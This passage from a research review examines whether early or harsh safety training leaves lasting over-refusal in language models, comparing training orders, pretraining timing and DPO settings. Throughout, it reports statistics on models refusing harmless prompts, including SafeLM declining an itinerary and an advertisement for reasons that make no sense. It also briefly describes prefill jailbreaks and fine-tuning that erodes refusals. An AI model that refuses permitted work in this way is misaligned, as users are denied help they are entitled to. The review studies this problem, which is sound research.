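where $C$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian) and $\rho$ is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. Doubling the curvature doubles the upper limit on the damage, and doubling the distance the weights move quadruples it.

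BBQ and ToxiGen had sharper minima than the capability tasks, while SaFeRDialogues did not, which matches how little of it the model forgot. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting across the tasks, but there were only six of them, and Ung and colleagues estimated each curvature from 50 training examples. A higher learning rate in the second stage also caused more forgetting, as the formula predicts, because it moves the weights further.

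Curvature alone can't explain why the BBQ score fell 43 points after training on ARC but only 14 after CommonsenseQA 2.0, because the curvature after BBQ training is the same in both cases. The format of the answers probably matters. About half of the BBQ training questions give too little information, so the correct choice is "can't be answered". ARC questions look similar but always have a definite answer. If the BBQ test has the same balance, a model that answers every answerable question correctly but never chooses "can't be answered" would score about 50%. The scores after ARC and CommonsenseQA were 54.6% and 51.2%. Ung and colleagues also observe that models do much worse on the unanswerable questions. Much of the drop may therefore have come from the model no longer withholding answers.

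That is a learned form of caution, though not the same as refusing a harmful request, and 100 steps of unrelated training removed most of it. Retraining on 5% of the safety data, or for five steps on all of it, restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The model may have recovered so quickly because it kept a latent trace of the earlier training, or because the task is easy to learn. Giving the same small amount of training to a model that had never seen the task would distinguish between these explanations.

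### Chat models trained in both orders

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used DPO and LoRA, as Plaut did, but on ordinary chat requests. They started with an SFT version of Llama 3 and trained it on 10,000 safety examples and 10,000 helpfulness examples. The harmless rate is the share of safe answers to AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. The helpful win rate is the share of ordinary prompts for which a judge preferred the model's answer to a comparison answer.

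| Training | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.73 | 50.00 | 48.37 |
| DPO, safety only | 90.38 | 35.90 | 63.14 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.46 | 77.23 | 57.85 |
| DPO, safety then helpfulness | 56.53 | 72.29 | 64.41 |
| DPO, helpfulness then safety | 75.07 | 62.36 | 68.72 |
| New method, safety then helpfulness | 99.26 | 73.23 | 86.25 |
| New method, helpfulness then safety | 99.79 | 64.38 | 82.09 |

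Applying Plaut's formula to the ordinary DPO rows gives a safety persistence of $(56.53 - 38.46)/(90.38 - 38.46)$, or 0.35, and a helpfulness persistence of 0.64. Plaut found roughly 0.84 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. In the DPO rows, helpfulness training persisted more than safety training, and the later stage had the larger influence. The harmless rate was 18.5 points higher when safety training came last, and the win rate was 9.9 points higher when helpfulness training came last.

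The new method changes the safety data by using a language model to combine a harmful request and a harmless one into a single message, such as a question about how to get someone's car towed illegally followed by one about cognitive behavioural therapy. The model in training writes eight answers to each combined message, and the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one form the training pair. This favours answers that decline the harmful part and help with the rest.

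With this data, the harmless rate stayed above 99% in either order, so putting helpfulness training last barely weakened it. The two orders differed by 4.16 points on average score, nearly all of it from helpfulness, which was 8.85 points higher when helpfulness training came last. Huang, Lin and colleagues describe the method as robust to order, which is fair for safety, but the helpfulness gap is large.

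The ordinary DPO model's win rate was 4.9 points below that of the model trained on helpfulness alone when safety training came first, and 14.9 points below when it came last. These results are relevant to the hypothesis, but a low win rate can result from short or vague answers as well as refusals, and the study didn't test harmless prompts that seem harmful.

### Two kinds of refusal

Only one of the experiments here that tested both training orders also counted refusals of harmless prompts. It varied the order of safety training and training to admit ignorance. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wanted models that decline both harmful requests and questions they can't answer reliably. They fine-tuned three released chat models with SFT on each kind of data alone, on both in each order, and on the two datasets shuffled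 together. The table shows the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that each version refused, as judged by GPT-5.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 26.4 | 35.3 | 82.8 |
| Knowledge refusals only | 59.6 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Safety only | 12.4 | 20.4 | 79.6 |
| Safety, then knowledge refusals | 74.8 | 65.8 | 84.2 |
| Knowledge refusals, then safety | 15.2 | 18.2 | 32.4 |
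| Shuffled together | 16.0 | 22.4 | 35.8 |

Safety-first training produced 48 to 60 percentage points more over-refusal than the reverse order, which at first sight supports the hypothesis. Son and colleagues suggest that early safety training suppresses answers broadly, before the knowledge stage can teach the model to refuse more selectively.

A simpler and likely explanation is that the knowledge stage overrode the effect of the safety data when it came second. Over-refusal was low when the safety data came last. That data came from FalseReject, whose examples teach models to refuse harmful prompts but answer those that only seem harmful. On its own, the safety stage cut over-refusal from 26.4% to 12.4% in Llama and from 35.3% to 20.4% in Qwen, while the knowledge stage increased it.

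The knowledge-first runs are therefore closer to this report's question than the safety-first ones. In them, an early stage made the model refuse more than half of the safe prompts, and later data taught it to answer them. Applying the persistence formula to refusals, with the safety-only model as the control, gives $(15.2 - 12.4)/(59.6 - 12.4)$, or 0.06, for Llama and −0.06 for Qwen, so almost none of the early over-refusal remained in either model. The formula isn't meaningful for Gemma, where knowledge training alone reduced over-refusal and the two stages together reduced it much further than either alone.

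The safety-first versions refused 11 to 16 percentage points more safe prompts than the versions trained on knowledge refusals alone, even though the safety stage by itself had reduced over-refusal in two of the models. The knowledge stage may have built on a tendency to decline some harmless questions that began in safety training. After safety training alone, Llama declined 32% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, up from 17%, even though it answered more XSTest prompts. The extra training could also have had an effect of its own, because the safety-first versions had twice as many stages and there was no neutral-data control to rule this out.

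Son and colleagues found evidence in model activations that refusing unanswerable prompts is related to refusing unsafe ones. They compared the average change in activations when a prompt became unanswerable with the change when it became unsafe. At the layer where the directions of these changes were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 (1 would mean identical directions). This may be why training a model to say it doesn't know also makes it refuse prompts that only sound harmful.

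The exact rates may be unreliable. The released Llama refused every unsafe XSTest prompt but only 21% of AdvBench prompts, which is odd for a model with safety training. Two of Qwen's rates, 18.2% and 65.8%, don't correspond to a whole number of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Son and colleagues don't report how much the rates vary between seeds, but an order effect of about 50 points in all three models is unlikely to be noise.

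### Order within safety training

Order can also matter within a single safety stage. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models of 8 or 9 billion weights on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, ordered from easy to hard. They started from public versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 whose safety behaviour other developers had removed. A pair counted as easy if the model's own answer to the prompt was already closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one.

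The simplest comparison changed only the order of the pairs. Across three safety benchmarks, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 23.5% of prompts with random order and 19.3% with a fixed easy-to-hard order. The full method reduced the average to 9.9%. It divides the pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty, draws from a growing pool of pairs within each stage, and replaces the reference model after each stage. Because the method changes more than the order of the pairs, the reduction can't all be credited to order.

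With random order, Llama refused 0.1% of safe XSTest prompts, Qwen 0.0% and Yi 1.6%. With the full method, the rates were 0.3%, 0.0% and 1.1%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the method preserves near-zero over-refusal. These rates are too close to zero to show whether one order creates more caution than another. The study also has no hard-to-easy run, which would be the closest match to starting with harsh examples, and no helpfulness stage afterwards.

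After training on several thousand safety pairs, these models rejected many harmful requests but refused at most a few safe XSTest prompts. Repeated safety training doesn't always produce the kind of over-refusal that XSTest detects, so an experiment on whether over-refusal persists first has to confirm that its early training stage produced some.

### Safety before or after reasoning training

Reasoning models go through another stage of training, in which they learn to work through a problem before answering. The starting model has often had safety training already, so this stage shows what happens to that earlier safety. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports a harmful score of 16.7 for the model before reasoning training and 60.4 for the reasoning model, s1.1-32B. Safety training afterwards restored safety but reduced accuracy on reasoning problems.

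Safety training after reasoning training can make a model refuse many more harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts before safety training. It refused 41.2% after training with SafePATH and 36.4% after training with STAR-1, two safety methods designed for reasoning models.

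*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training on only ten examples made reasoning models much safer, sometimes about as safe as training on 1,000 did. When all ten were harmful prompts answered with a fixed safety template, the model learned to connect the template with refusing and began to over-refuse significantly. This training stage was harsh in that its examples were uniform, although it was tiny and came last.

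These results show that late safety training can cause over-refusal and that reasoning training can weaken safety learned earlier. They don't show whether reasoning training would also remove over-refusal learned earlier. Testing that would require training one copy of a model on safety data before reasoning training and another copy on the same data after it, then giving both copies harmless prompts.

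### Why the results differ

Lost helpfulness allows a closer comparison of Plaut and the chat study. In both, models trained only for safety were less helpful than models trained only for helpfulness. The table shows how much of that gap remained after both stages of training. The remaining gap is a closer measure of over-refusal than a safety score is, although a model can be unhelpful without refusing.

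| Study | Gap remaining, safety first (%) | Gap remaining, safety last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut, β = 0.05 | 82 | 87 |
| Plaut, β = 0.1 | 72 | 97 |
| Huang, Lin and colleagues, ordinary DPO | 12 | 36 |

In every row, safety training reduced helpfulness more when it came last, contrary to the hypothesis. The difference at β = 0.05 is too small to mean much by itself. The loss that remains after early safety training varies widely, from 12% to 82%.

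The training method can't explain that variation, because both studies used DPO with LoRA. The strength of the helpfulness stage is a more plausible explanation. Helpfulness training alone raised the chat model's win rate from 50% to 77% but didn't change the average helpfulness of Plaut's agents. After such a weak second stage, the effects of almost any first stage would seem to persist. Training the agents on helpfulness for longer, or with preference pairs that favor completing a task safely over stopping to ask, would show whether their caution is hard to remove or whether the original data did little to discourage it.

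The training method may matter more in the other studies that compared both orders. Ung and colleagues and Son and colleagues used SFT, which has no reference model, and both found that the last stage had the larger effect. This fits the theories in which later training quickly overrides earlier behaviour. But the chat study found the same pattern with DPO, so DPO doesn't by itself preserve the effects of an early stage.

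The studies also measured different things. A drop in BBQ accuracy means a model gives more wrong answers about social groups. A higher ToolEmu safety score often means an agent asks before acting, and a lower AdvBench score means a model helps with a larger number of plainly harmful requests. Any of these could change while refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful stayed the same.

Similarity between the two stages' training data may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Training on ARC erased most of the caution learned from BBQ, probably because ARC's questions have the same form and always call for an answer, but it barely affected the open-ended replies learned from SaFeRDialogues. Similarly, FalseReject removed early over-refusal in two models by training them on the kind of prompt they had been refusing. Ordinary helpfulness data contains few such prompts, so it might leave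 those refusals largely in place. Researchers could test this by following the same harsh refusal stage with two versions of the helpfulness data that differ only in whether they include seemingly harmful prompts with proper answers.

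## Experiments that change when safety data enters pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments start from a finished base model, so even their first stage comes late in training. Developers can also put safety data into pretraining, long before any helpfulness training. Sam and colleagues tested this most directly. Starting earlier didn't increase their models' refusals of ordinary harmless requests under normal sampling, and may have slightly reduced them. Other work suggests that later fine-tuning affects over-refusal much more.

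### The start-time study

Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of educational web text, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They added safety material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text that classifiers had rated safe. They then instruction-tuned all the models on the same mix of ordinary conversations and safety examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

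The safety material was the mixture described earlier: rewritten harmful text, refusal dialogues and a special marker that signals harmful text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) created it for *Safety Pretraining*, where they scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). One rewrite turned a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about a painful part of the country's history. The refusal dialogues came from text that scored 4 or 5. The refusals in them are polite, give a reason and sometimes offer an alternative. Maini, Goyal and colleagues also rewrote these dialogues as educational articles about ethics. They placed the marker at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length.

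Sam and colleagues generated answers in two ways. The first was ordinary sampling, in which the model draws each token at random from its ten most likely choices, favouring the likelier ones. The second was SafeBeam, which Maini and colleagues designed. It is a form of beam search, which extends several partial answers side by side and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam discards the half of the partial answers in which the marker is most likely to come next, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Both methods use the same model weights.

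### Refusals of harmless requests

Sam and colleagues measured over-refusal using requests from Alpaca. A judge model classified the answers as helpful, unhelpful, partial refusals or full refusals. With ordinary sampling, models that started safety training 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining complied slightly more often than the others. Sam and colleagues suggest that models learn more efficiently from high-quality synthetic text. If so, the higher compliance reflects greater ability rather than less caution.

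The difference may also be due to chance. The results appear only in a bar chart, which seems to cover 300 requests per model. If two models each refused about 5% of 300 requests, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points. The study therefore makes a large increase in refusals unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one.

Under SafeBeam, introducing safety data earlier led to slightly more refusals, but the answers that complied were more helpful. SafeBeam also cut some answers short because the model had produced the marker. A company could replace these shortened answers with a standard refusal message, so users would experience them as refusals too.

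This is the only over-refusal result in the study that points towards the hypothesis. Since the same weights didn't refuse more under ordinary sampling, the early start probably strengthened the link between the marker and certain content, and SafeBeam turned that link into refusals. Labelling errors may have added to the effect, because a model that starts earlier is trained on more of them. Maini and colleagues gave each passage the higher of two classifiers' scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags some harmless text.

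### Safety, ability and separability

Introducing safety data earlier in pretraining didn't always make models safer. With ordinary sampling, base models given it from 20% or 60% of the way through gave the fewest harmful completions. After further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 20% start worked best. With SafeBeam, a 0% start worked best in both tests. But when Sam and colleagues added text optimised to break each model's safety training, the attack worked much less well against SafeBeam with a 20% or 60% start. Under ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference to the attack's success.

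Maini and colleagues' results show that the effect of a difference in pretraining can disappear and then return. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded at each stage.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining, ordinary sampling | Safety pretraining, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
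| After maths fine-tuning | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

After instruction tuning, the models looked almost equally safe. One pass of training on harmless maths problems brought back a safety gap of nearly 16 points, even without SafeBeam. Over-refusal could likewise look similar across models after instruction tuning and then diverge. Neither study shows whether this happens, because both tested safety, not over-refusal, after the maths stage.

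Early safety data did little damage to general ability. Maini and colleagues' model averaged 42.8% across nine benchmarks when trained with raw web data and 42.9% with the rewritten text, refusals and ethics articles, although its maths score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The similar averages count against the worry that safety data constrains a model before it has learned the basics.

Sam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's final-layer activations to separate safe from harmful web text. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranked a random harmful passage above a random safe one. The scores ranged from about 0.78 to 0.83 and were highest when the marker was present from the start. Lu and colleagues reduced over-refusal by separating harmful prompts from seemingly harmful ones before refusal training, so better separation might help explain why early safety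 data didn't increase refusals. But the improvement was small, and most safe web text doesn't look harmful.

### Prompts that look harmful

Alpaca requests rarely look dangerous, so PHTest is a more demanding test. Maini and colleagues gave 300 of its harmless prompts to one model with standard pretraining and one with safety pretraining, both with nearly the same instruction tuning. They found that the safety-pretrained model did not refuse more often and was somewhat more helpful. In their introduction, however, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, which doesn't match these results.

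*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found more over-refusal in SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. On 300 Alpaca requests, SafeLM scored 88.7% for helpfulness, which the paper used to detect over-refusal, while a model with ordinary pretraining scored 93.7%. SafeLM declined to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, saying the style was culturally inappropriate, and a diaper advertisement, saying the product was for children.

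Both refusals follow the pattern of the pretraining dialogues, with a polite refusal, a reason and an alternative, but the reasons make no sense. Kim and Kim found that replacing stock refusals with reasons reduced over-refusal in fine-tuning, but a model can also learn to give reasons that don't apply, as SafeLM did.

These results don't show that safety pretraining caused the refusals, because SafeLM also had six times as many pretraining tokens as the ordinary model and different fine-tuning data. SafeLM's answers were also better on average by one measure, with a judge preferring them to reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary model's.

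### The same base model with different fine-tuning

*Safety Pretraining* varied the pretraining and kept the fine-tuning almost the same. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes a comparison that varied only the fine-tuning. SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts in the paper's over-refusal tests, OR-Bench and XSTest. SafeLM's base model refused 17.3% when it was given the paper's own fine-tuning instead. Both models had the same pretraining, so the fine-tuning must account for the 16-point difference.

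The drop probably comes from the changed answers to safety prompts more than from the share of safety data, which was about 10% in both fine-tuning mixes. The new mix took its safety prompts from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which SafeLM's developers had also used, but a language model wrote new answers based on a written set of values. Liu and colleagues found that WildJailbreak's answers were the most repetitive of the three safety datasets they compared, so uniform refusals may have caused some of SafeLM's over-refusal. The ordinary conversations also differed between the mixes. SafeLM became easier to jailbreak after the new fine-tuning, so some of the drop may reflect weaker safety training.

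The researchers inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the pretraining documents for the project's own models. The 1.7-billion-parameter versions, including one whose reflections gave reasons for refusing, refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of harmless prompts. SafeLM's pretraining data included refusal dialogues, but after the same fine-tuning its base model refused only slightly more than 17.2%.

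*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also reports a better test of timing, using models with 3 billion parameters. One version was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only near the end. Both were trained on exactly the same tokens, so the amount of safety data was the same. The early version chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often, but the late version resisted jailbreaks at least as well.

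The researchers then trained the finished models further on chemistry material. The model given safety data early kept its advantage in the dilemmas. However, every model became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Direct requests succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and between 20% and 60% afterward, and introducing safety data early did not clearly limit the increase. Over-refusal is closer to refusing harmful requests than to choosing well in a dilemma, so the refusal results count against a lasting effect.

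Sam and colleagues did find that early safety data protected models during later fine-tuning. Their pretraining text included full refusal dialogues but the reflections mostly didn't, which may explain the disagreement.

### Early habits that depend on later data

Li and colleagues show that fine-tuning can hide a behaviour that a model was trained on throughout pretraining. They inserted a short safety verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining data, so that the model would learn to check its own writing and stop if the text became unsafe. They tested models with an attack that supplies the first few characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The table shows how often the models continued without refusing.

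| Where the model saw safety verdicts | Continued without refusing (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 91.9 |
| Pretraining only | 91.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.2 |
| Both | 10.9 |

Verdicts in pretraining alone had almost no effect on this test, but they made a large difference when the fine-tuning data also contained them. This resembles a latent trace, an effect of early training that appears only after related later training. If refusals work the same way, early harsh training might increase over-refusal mainly when the later data contains similar refusals. Li and colleagues didn't test that. Their model with verdicts in both stages scored 96.0% for helpfulness on Alpaca, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model, a difference of only seven requests out of 300.

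Fine-tuning can reverse the effect of early data. *Alignment Pretraining* added synthetic documents about AI systems to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the base model choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, but after identical SFT and DPO, that model chose them less often than one trained without the extra documents. The paper suggests that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

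Models that saw documents about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining chose harmful actions 13.2% of the time after fine-tuning. Models that saw them only in the last 1% of base training, with about a tenth as much synthetic data, did so 15.2% of the time, so most of the benefit didn't depend on starting early. These tests measured choices in scenarios about AI behaviour, not refusals of harmless requests.

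### Early safety data and early harsh penalties

In the start-time study, models that began seeing safety data earlier also had more of it available. It was available for all 600 billion tokens with a start at 0%, but only for the last 240 billion with a start at 60%. The models that started earliest still didn't refuse more under ordinary sampling. This makes it less likely that either more safety data or an earlier start greatly increases over-refusal, though a small increase from the extra data could have cancelled out a small decrease from the earlier start.

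The safety training was also mild. During pretraining, the model learned to predict text in which someone declines a harmful request, and it received no penalty for helping with one. The refusals gave reasons instead of repeating one blanket sentence. Maini and colleagues also replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, so the dialogues didn't teach the model to refuse only when it was acting as an assistant. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that any early safety data makes a model over-cautious, but they provide little evidence about the effects of early blanket refusals or heavy penalties.

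Larger models may also respond differently. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the advantage of early reflections in the moral dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 in one with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens. The advantage in jailbreak resistance didn't grow. If over-refusal behaves like the dilemma choices, a study of models with 1.7 billion weights could miss an effect that appears in larger ones.

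## Tests for hysteresis and for traces inside the network

Hysteresis is the kind of path dependence closest to the hypothesis. It occurs when a developer raises a training pressure and lowers it again, but the model doesn't return to its earlier behavior. Pollanen (2026) reports hysteresis in DPO in *The Viscosity of Logic*, but longer training could also explain the result. Other researchers have found that networks that behave alike can still differ internally or respond differently to further training. One study has linked over-refusal to a model's training history, but nobody has yet traced it to a particular internal difference of this kind.

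### A DPO experiment with two paths

Pollanen trained copies of Mistral-7B, an open base model, with DPO along two paths. The first path ran for 200 steps with β at 0.01. The second ran for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01, so both paths ended at the same setting. Each path had five seeds.

Pollanen then scored the models on short sets of questions. The score is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, adjusted for length, so a positive score means the model favours the right answer.

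| Type of question | Number of questions | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3 | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | 4 | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | 2 | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that training at the higher β did damage that lowering β didn't repair, and compares this to metal that hardens as it is worked. If refusals behaved the same way, harsh training could leave a model cautious even after the developer relaxed the settings.

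The main problem is that the second path had twice as many steps. Pollanen trained no models for 400 steps at 0.01, so the lower scores could come from the extra training alone.

The question sets are also tiny. A fall of 0.41 in the average of three logic scores is a total fall of 1.23, which could come from one question. In a single 200-step run at β = 0.01, the three scores were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so their average is weak evidence about logic in general. The scores also vary a lot between runs. That same run scored +1.25 on resisting false claims, 2 points above the five-seed average of −0.75 at the same settings. This gap is about twice the difference between the two paths.

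Pollanen also ran a Wilcoxon test, which uses the direction and rank of the differences and doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve. It gave p = 0.0625 for logic, the lowest two-sided value possible with five seeds (2 in 32), which occurs when all five differences point the same way. Five seeds are therefore too few for this test to reach the usual 5% threshold. The t-test results are weaker than they look, because a standard correction for three comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.017, and none of the three p-values is below that.

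Pollanen didn't measure refusals. The paper doesn't name the preference data either, so the training may have had little to do with safety.

### What a higher β does

Pollanen treats a higher β as more pressure to satisfy the preferences. The usual reading is nearly the opposite, that a higher β ties the model more closely to its reference. Pollanen moves towards the usual reading in the discussion, suggesting that when β is above about 0.01, the pull of the reference may dominate and hold the updates back.

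The gradient of the DPO loss shows when each reading holds. Let $\Delta = m(y_w) - m(y_l)$ be the gap that training tries to widen, so that the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The push towards a wider gap is

$$-\frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The first factor grows with β. The second shrinks as the gap widens, and it shrinks sooner when β is higher. At the start the gap is 0 and the push is β/2, so doubling β doubles the push. The table gives the push, multiplied by 1,000, for the two values of β Pollanen used.

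| Gap so far | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 88 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Until the gap reaches about 88, the higher β pushes the model harder, as Pollanen assumes. Beyond that, the lower β pushes harder and the model ends up further from its reference, which is how a lower β is usually interpreted.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found both effects in real training of a model with 4 billion weights. The experiment used plain gradient descent, which moves the weights in direct proportion to the gradient. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% across a twentyfold range. The model barely moved from the reference at the smallest values of β, but its final distance was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

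Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once the push falls below some small value $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ gives a final gap of

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

for β above $2\tau$. Below that value the push is too weak from the start, so the model stays where it is. With $\tau$ at 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate, the predicted gap is about 420 at β = 0.002, 280 at 0.01 and 170 at 0.02.

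Pollanen used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's recent size. This cancels the first factor, β, unless β is extremely small. Kruzhilov estimates that in two logged runs the cancellation fails only when β is around 0.00001 or lower, and that it works throughout the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Doubling β from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore shouldn't double the early updates. The remaining effect comes mostly from the second factor, which supports the usual reading.

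A rough check of Pollanen's figures suggests that the stage at β = 0.02 was not clearly harsher than the one at β = 0.01. In single runs, the final preference margin was 5.3 at β = 0.01 and 5.0 at β = 0.02, but it is unclear from the paper whether this margin is $\Delta$ or $\beta\Delta$. If it is $\beta\Delta$, the gaps were about 530 and 250, so the model had moved less far at the higher β. If it is $\Delta$, both gaps were about 5, where the second factor is close to one half for either β and AdamW would make nearly the same updates. The second path therefore looks more like a longer version of the first than a return from high pressure, which makes the missing 400-step control even more important.

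β is therefore a poor way to make safety training harsh. A clearer test would vary the share of refusals, raising it in steps and then lowering it again, and measure over-refusal at each level in both directions. Another copy would stay at the low level for the same number of steps.

Similar DPO losses also don't show that two models are in the same state. Kruzhilov trained two models with different values of β and learning rates chosen to offset the difference. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference model as the other, and their win rates on a chat benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points.

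### Networks that behave alike but differ inside

Early training can leave differences inside a model even when its behavior no longer shows any effect. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this with small image networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

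During 10,000 shared updates, both networks in 16 of 20 pairs reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Mutlu compared their activations using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether images that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. The resulting difference score averaged 0.139 in the matched pairs, on a scale where 0 means the two layers compared match perfectly.

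Further training didn't remove the difference. In five pairs that continued for 50,000 shared updates, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end. Five pairs are too few to show that the difference was growing, but it wasn't fading. A difference also remained when both early tasks used all ten digits, upright in one and rotated in the other, so it didn't depend on the networks learning separate sets of digits.

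These differences affected individual answers more than overall accuracy. At the end of the long run, the networks averaged 98.5% and 98.3% accuracy, and the two in a pair gave different answers for 2.9% of the test images. Their error rates add up to 3.2%, so they made very few of the same mistakes. Two language models with the same over-refusal rate could likewise refuse largely different prompts, so researchers comparing training orders should check which prompts each model refuses.

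The difference had only a small effect on later learning. Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 shared updates and trained a new classifier on the activations of each. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers differed by 0.58 percentage points on average. With 500 examples, they differed by 0.09 points, which Mutlu counts as practical equivalence.

Mutlu reports no pairs that learned the digits in the same order but with the images shuffled differently. Such pairs might also have diverged and stayed different, so the score may partly reflect any early difference in training rather than the order of the tasks. Language models are also far larger than these networks and learn a much less uniform task. The experiment shows that internal differences can persist even when networks behave the same, but a difference in activations isn't the same as a tendency to refuse.

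### History against the current state

A network's only record of its past is its current state, meaning its weights and the optimizer's running averages. If early harsh training affects how a model will respond to later training, it must do so through that state. Knowing the model's history helps predict the response only if researchers haven't measured the state well enough.

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested whether a network's training history helps predict how quickly it will learn, once its current state has been carefully measured. They trained small networks through 12 short tasks and then a shared task. At four points during the shared task, they copied each network, trained the copy for 100 updates on a new task and recorded how quickly its error fell. They then tried to predict that speed from 748 measurements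 of the current network, such as its losses, weights and gradients, both with and without a short summary of its training history.

The summary increased prediction error by 21% on six networks held back for testing, with an interval from 8% lower to 92% higher. Hofmann and Mäder had required an improvement of at least 10% to count history as useful. A larger model that read the history in sequence did no better and appeared to have overfitted. Because the test set was small, the study can't rule out modest benefits. Hofmann and Mäder estimate that reliably detecting a 10% gain would require at least 195 test histories.

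They also reset the least active units in some networks every 400 updates to check how long a known disturbance stayed visible. Training the copies revealed the disturbance immediately after a reset but not 100 or 200 updates later, although a small, unexplained effect appeared after 300.

History was more useful for predicting a distant outcome from early in training. In a separate set of 1,560 training runs, Hofmann and Mäder forecast each network's final error. After 12 of up to 240 passes through the data, a model that used the history so far had 30% less forecast error than one that took the current error as its forecast. After 48 passes, the two were about equally accurate. Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history helps only while the outcome is still hard to predict from the current state, but they formed this explanation after seeing the results.

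For language models, the current state usually means a few benchmark scores, which miss much more than 748 internal measurements do. Huang and colleagues found faster relearning after longer early safety training, which refusal rates alone wouldn't have revealed. Briefly training a copy of the model further can expose such differences, and it takes little enough compute that a developer can do it before choosing between two models.

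### Older findings about early training

Hofmann and Mäder summarise several older findings that resemble the hypothesis as background to their own test. In 2019, Achille, Rovere and Soatto described critical learning periods, in which defective input early in training had lasting effects on a network, comparable to those of a sensory deficit in a young animal. The same year, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto reported that regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) similarly mattered early in training and much less near the end.

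Ash and Adams (2020) found that warm-started networks, which continue training from an existing network, performed worse on new examples than networks trained from scratch. In reinforcement learning, Nikishin and colleagues (2022) described a primacy bias, or excessive reliance on early experience, and reduced it by resetting parts of the network. Lyle and colleagues (2023) and Dohare and colleagues (2024) studied a broader loss of plasticity, in which networks become worse at learning new things as training continues.

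Proposed causes of plasticity loss include growing weights and units that stop responding to changes in their input. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested text models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens, and found plasticity loss across this range. It appeared earlier in the smaller models. It also appeared when the mix of training languages stayed the same throughout, so a change of task isn't needed to cause it. The largest model tested is much smaller than the ones developers release as assistants.

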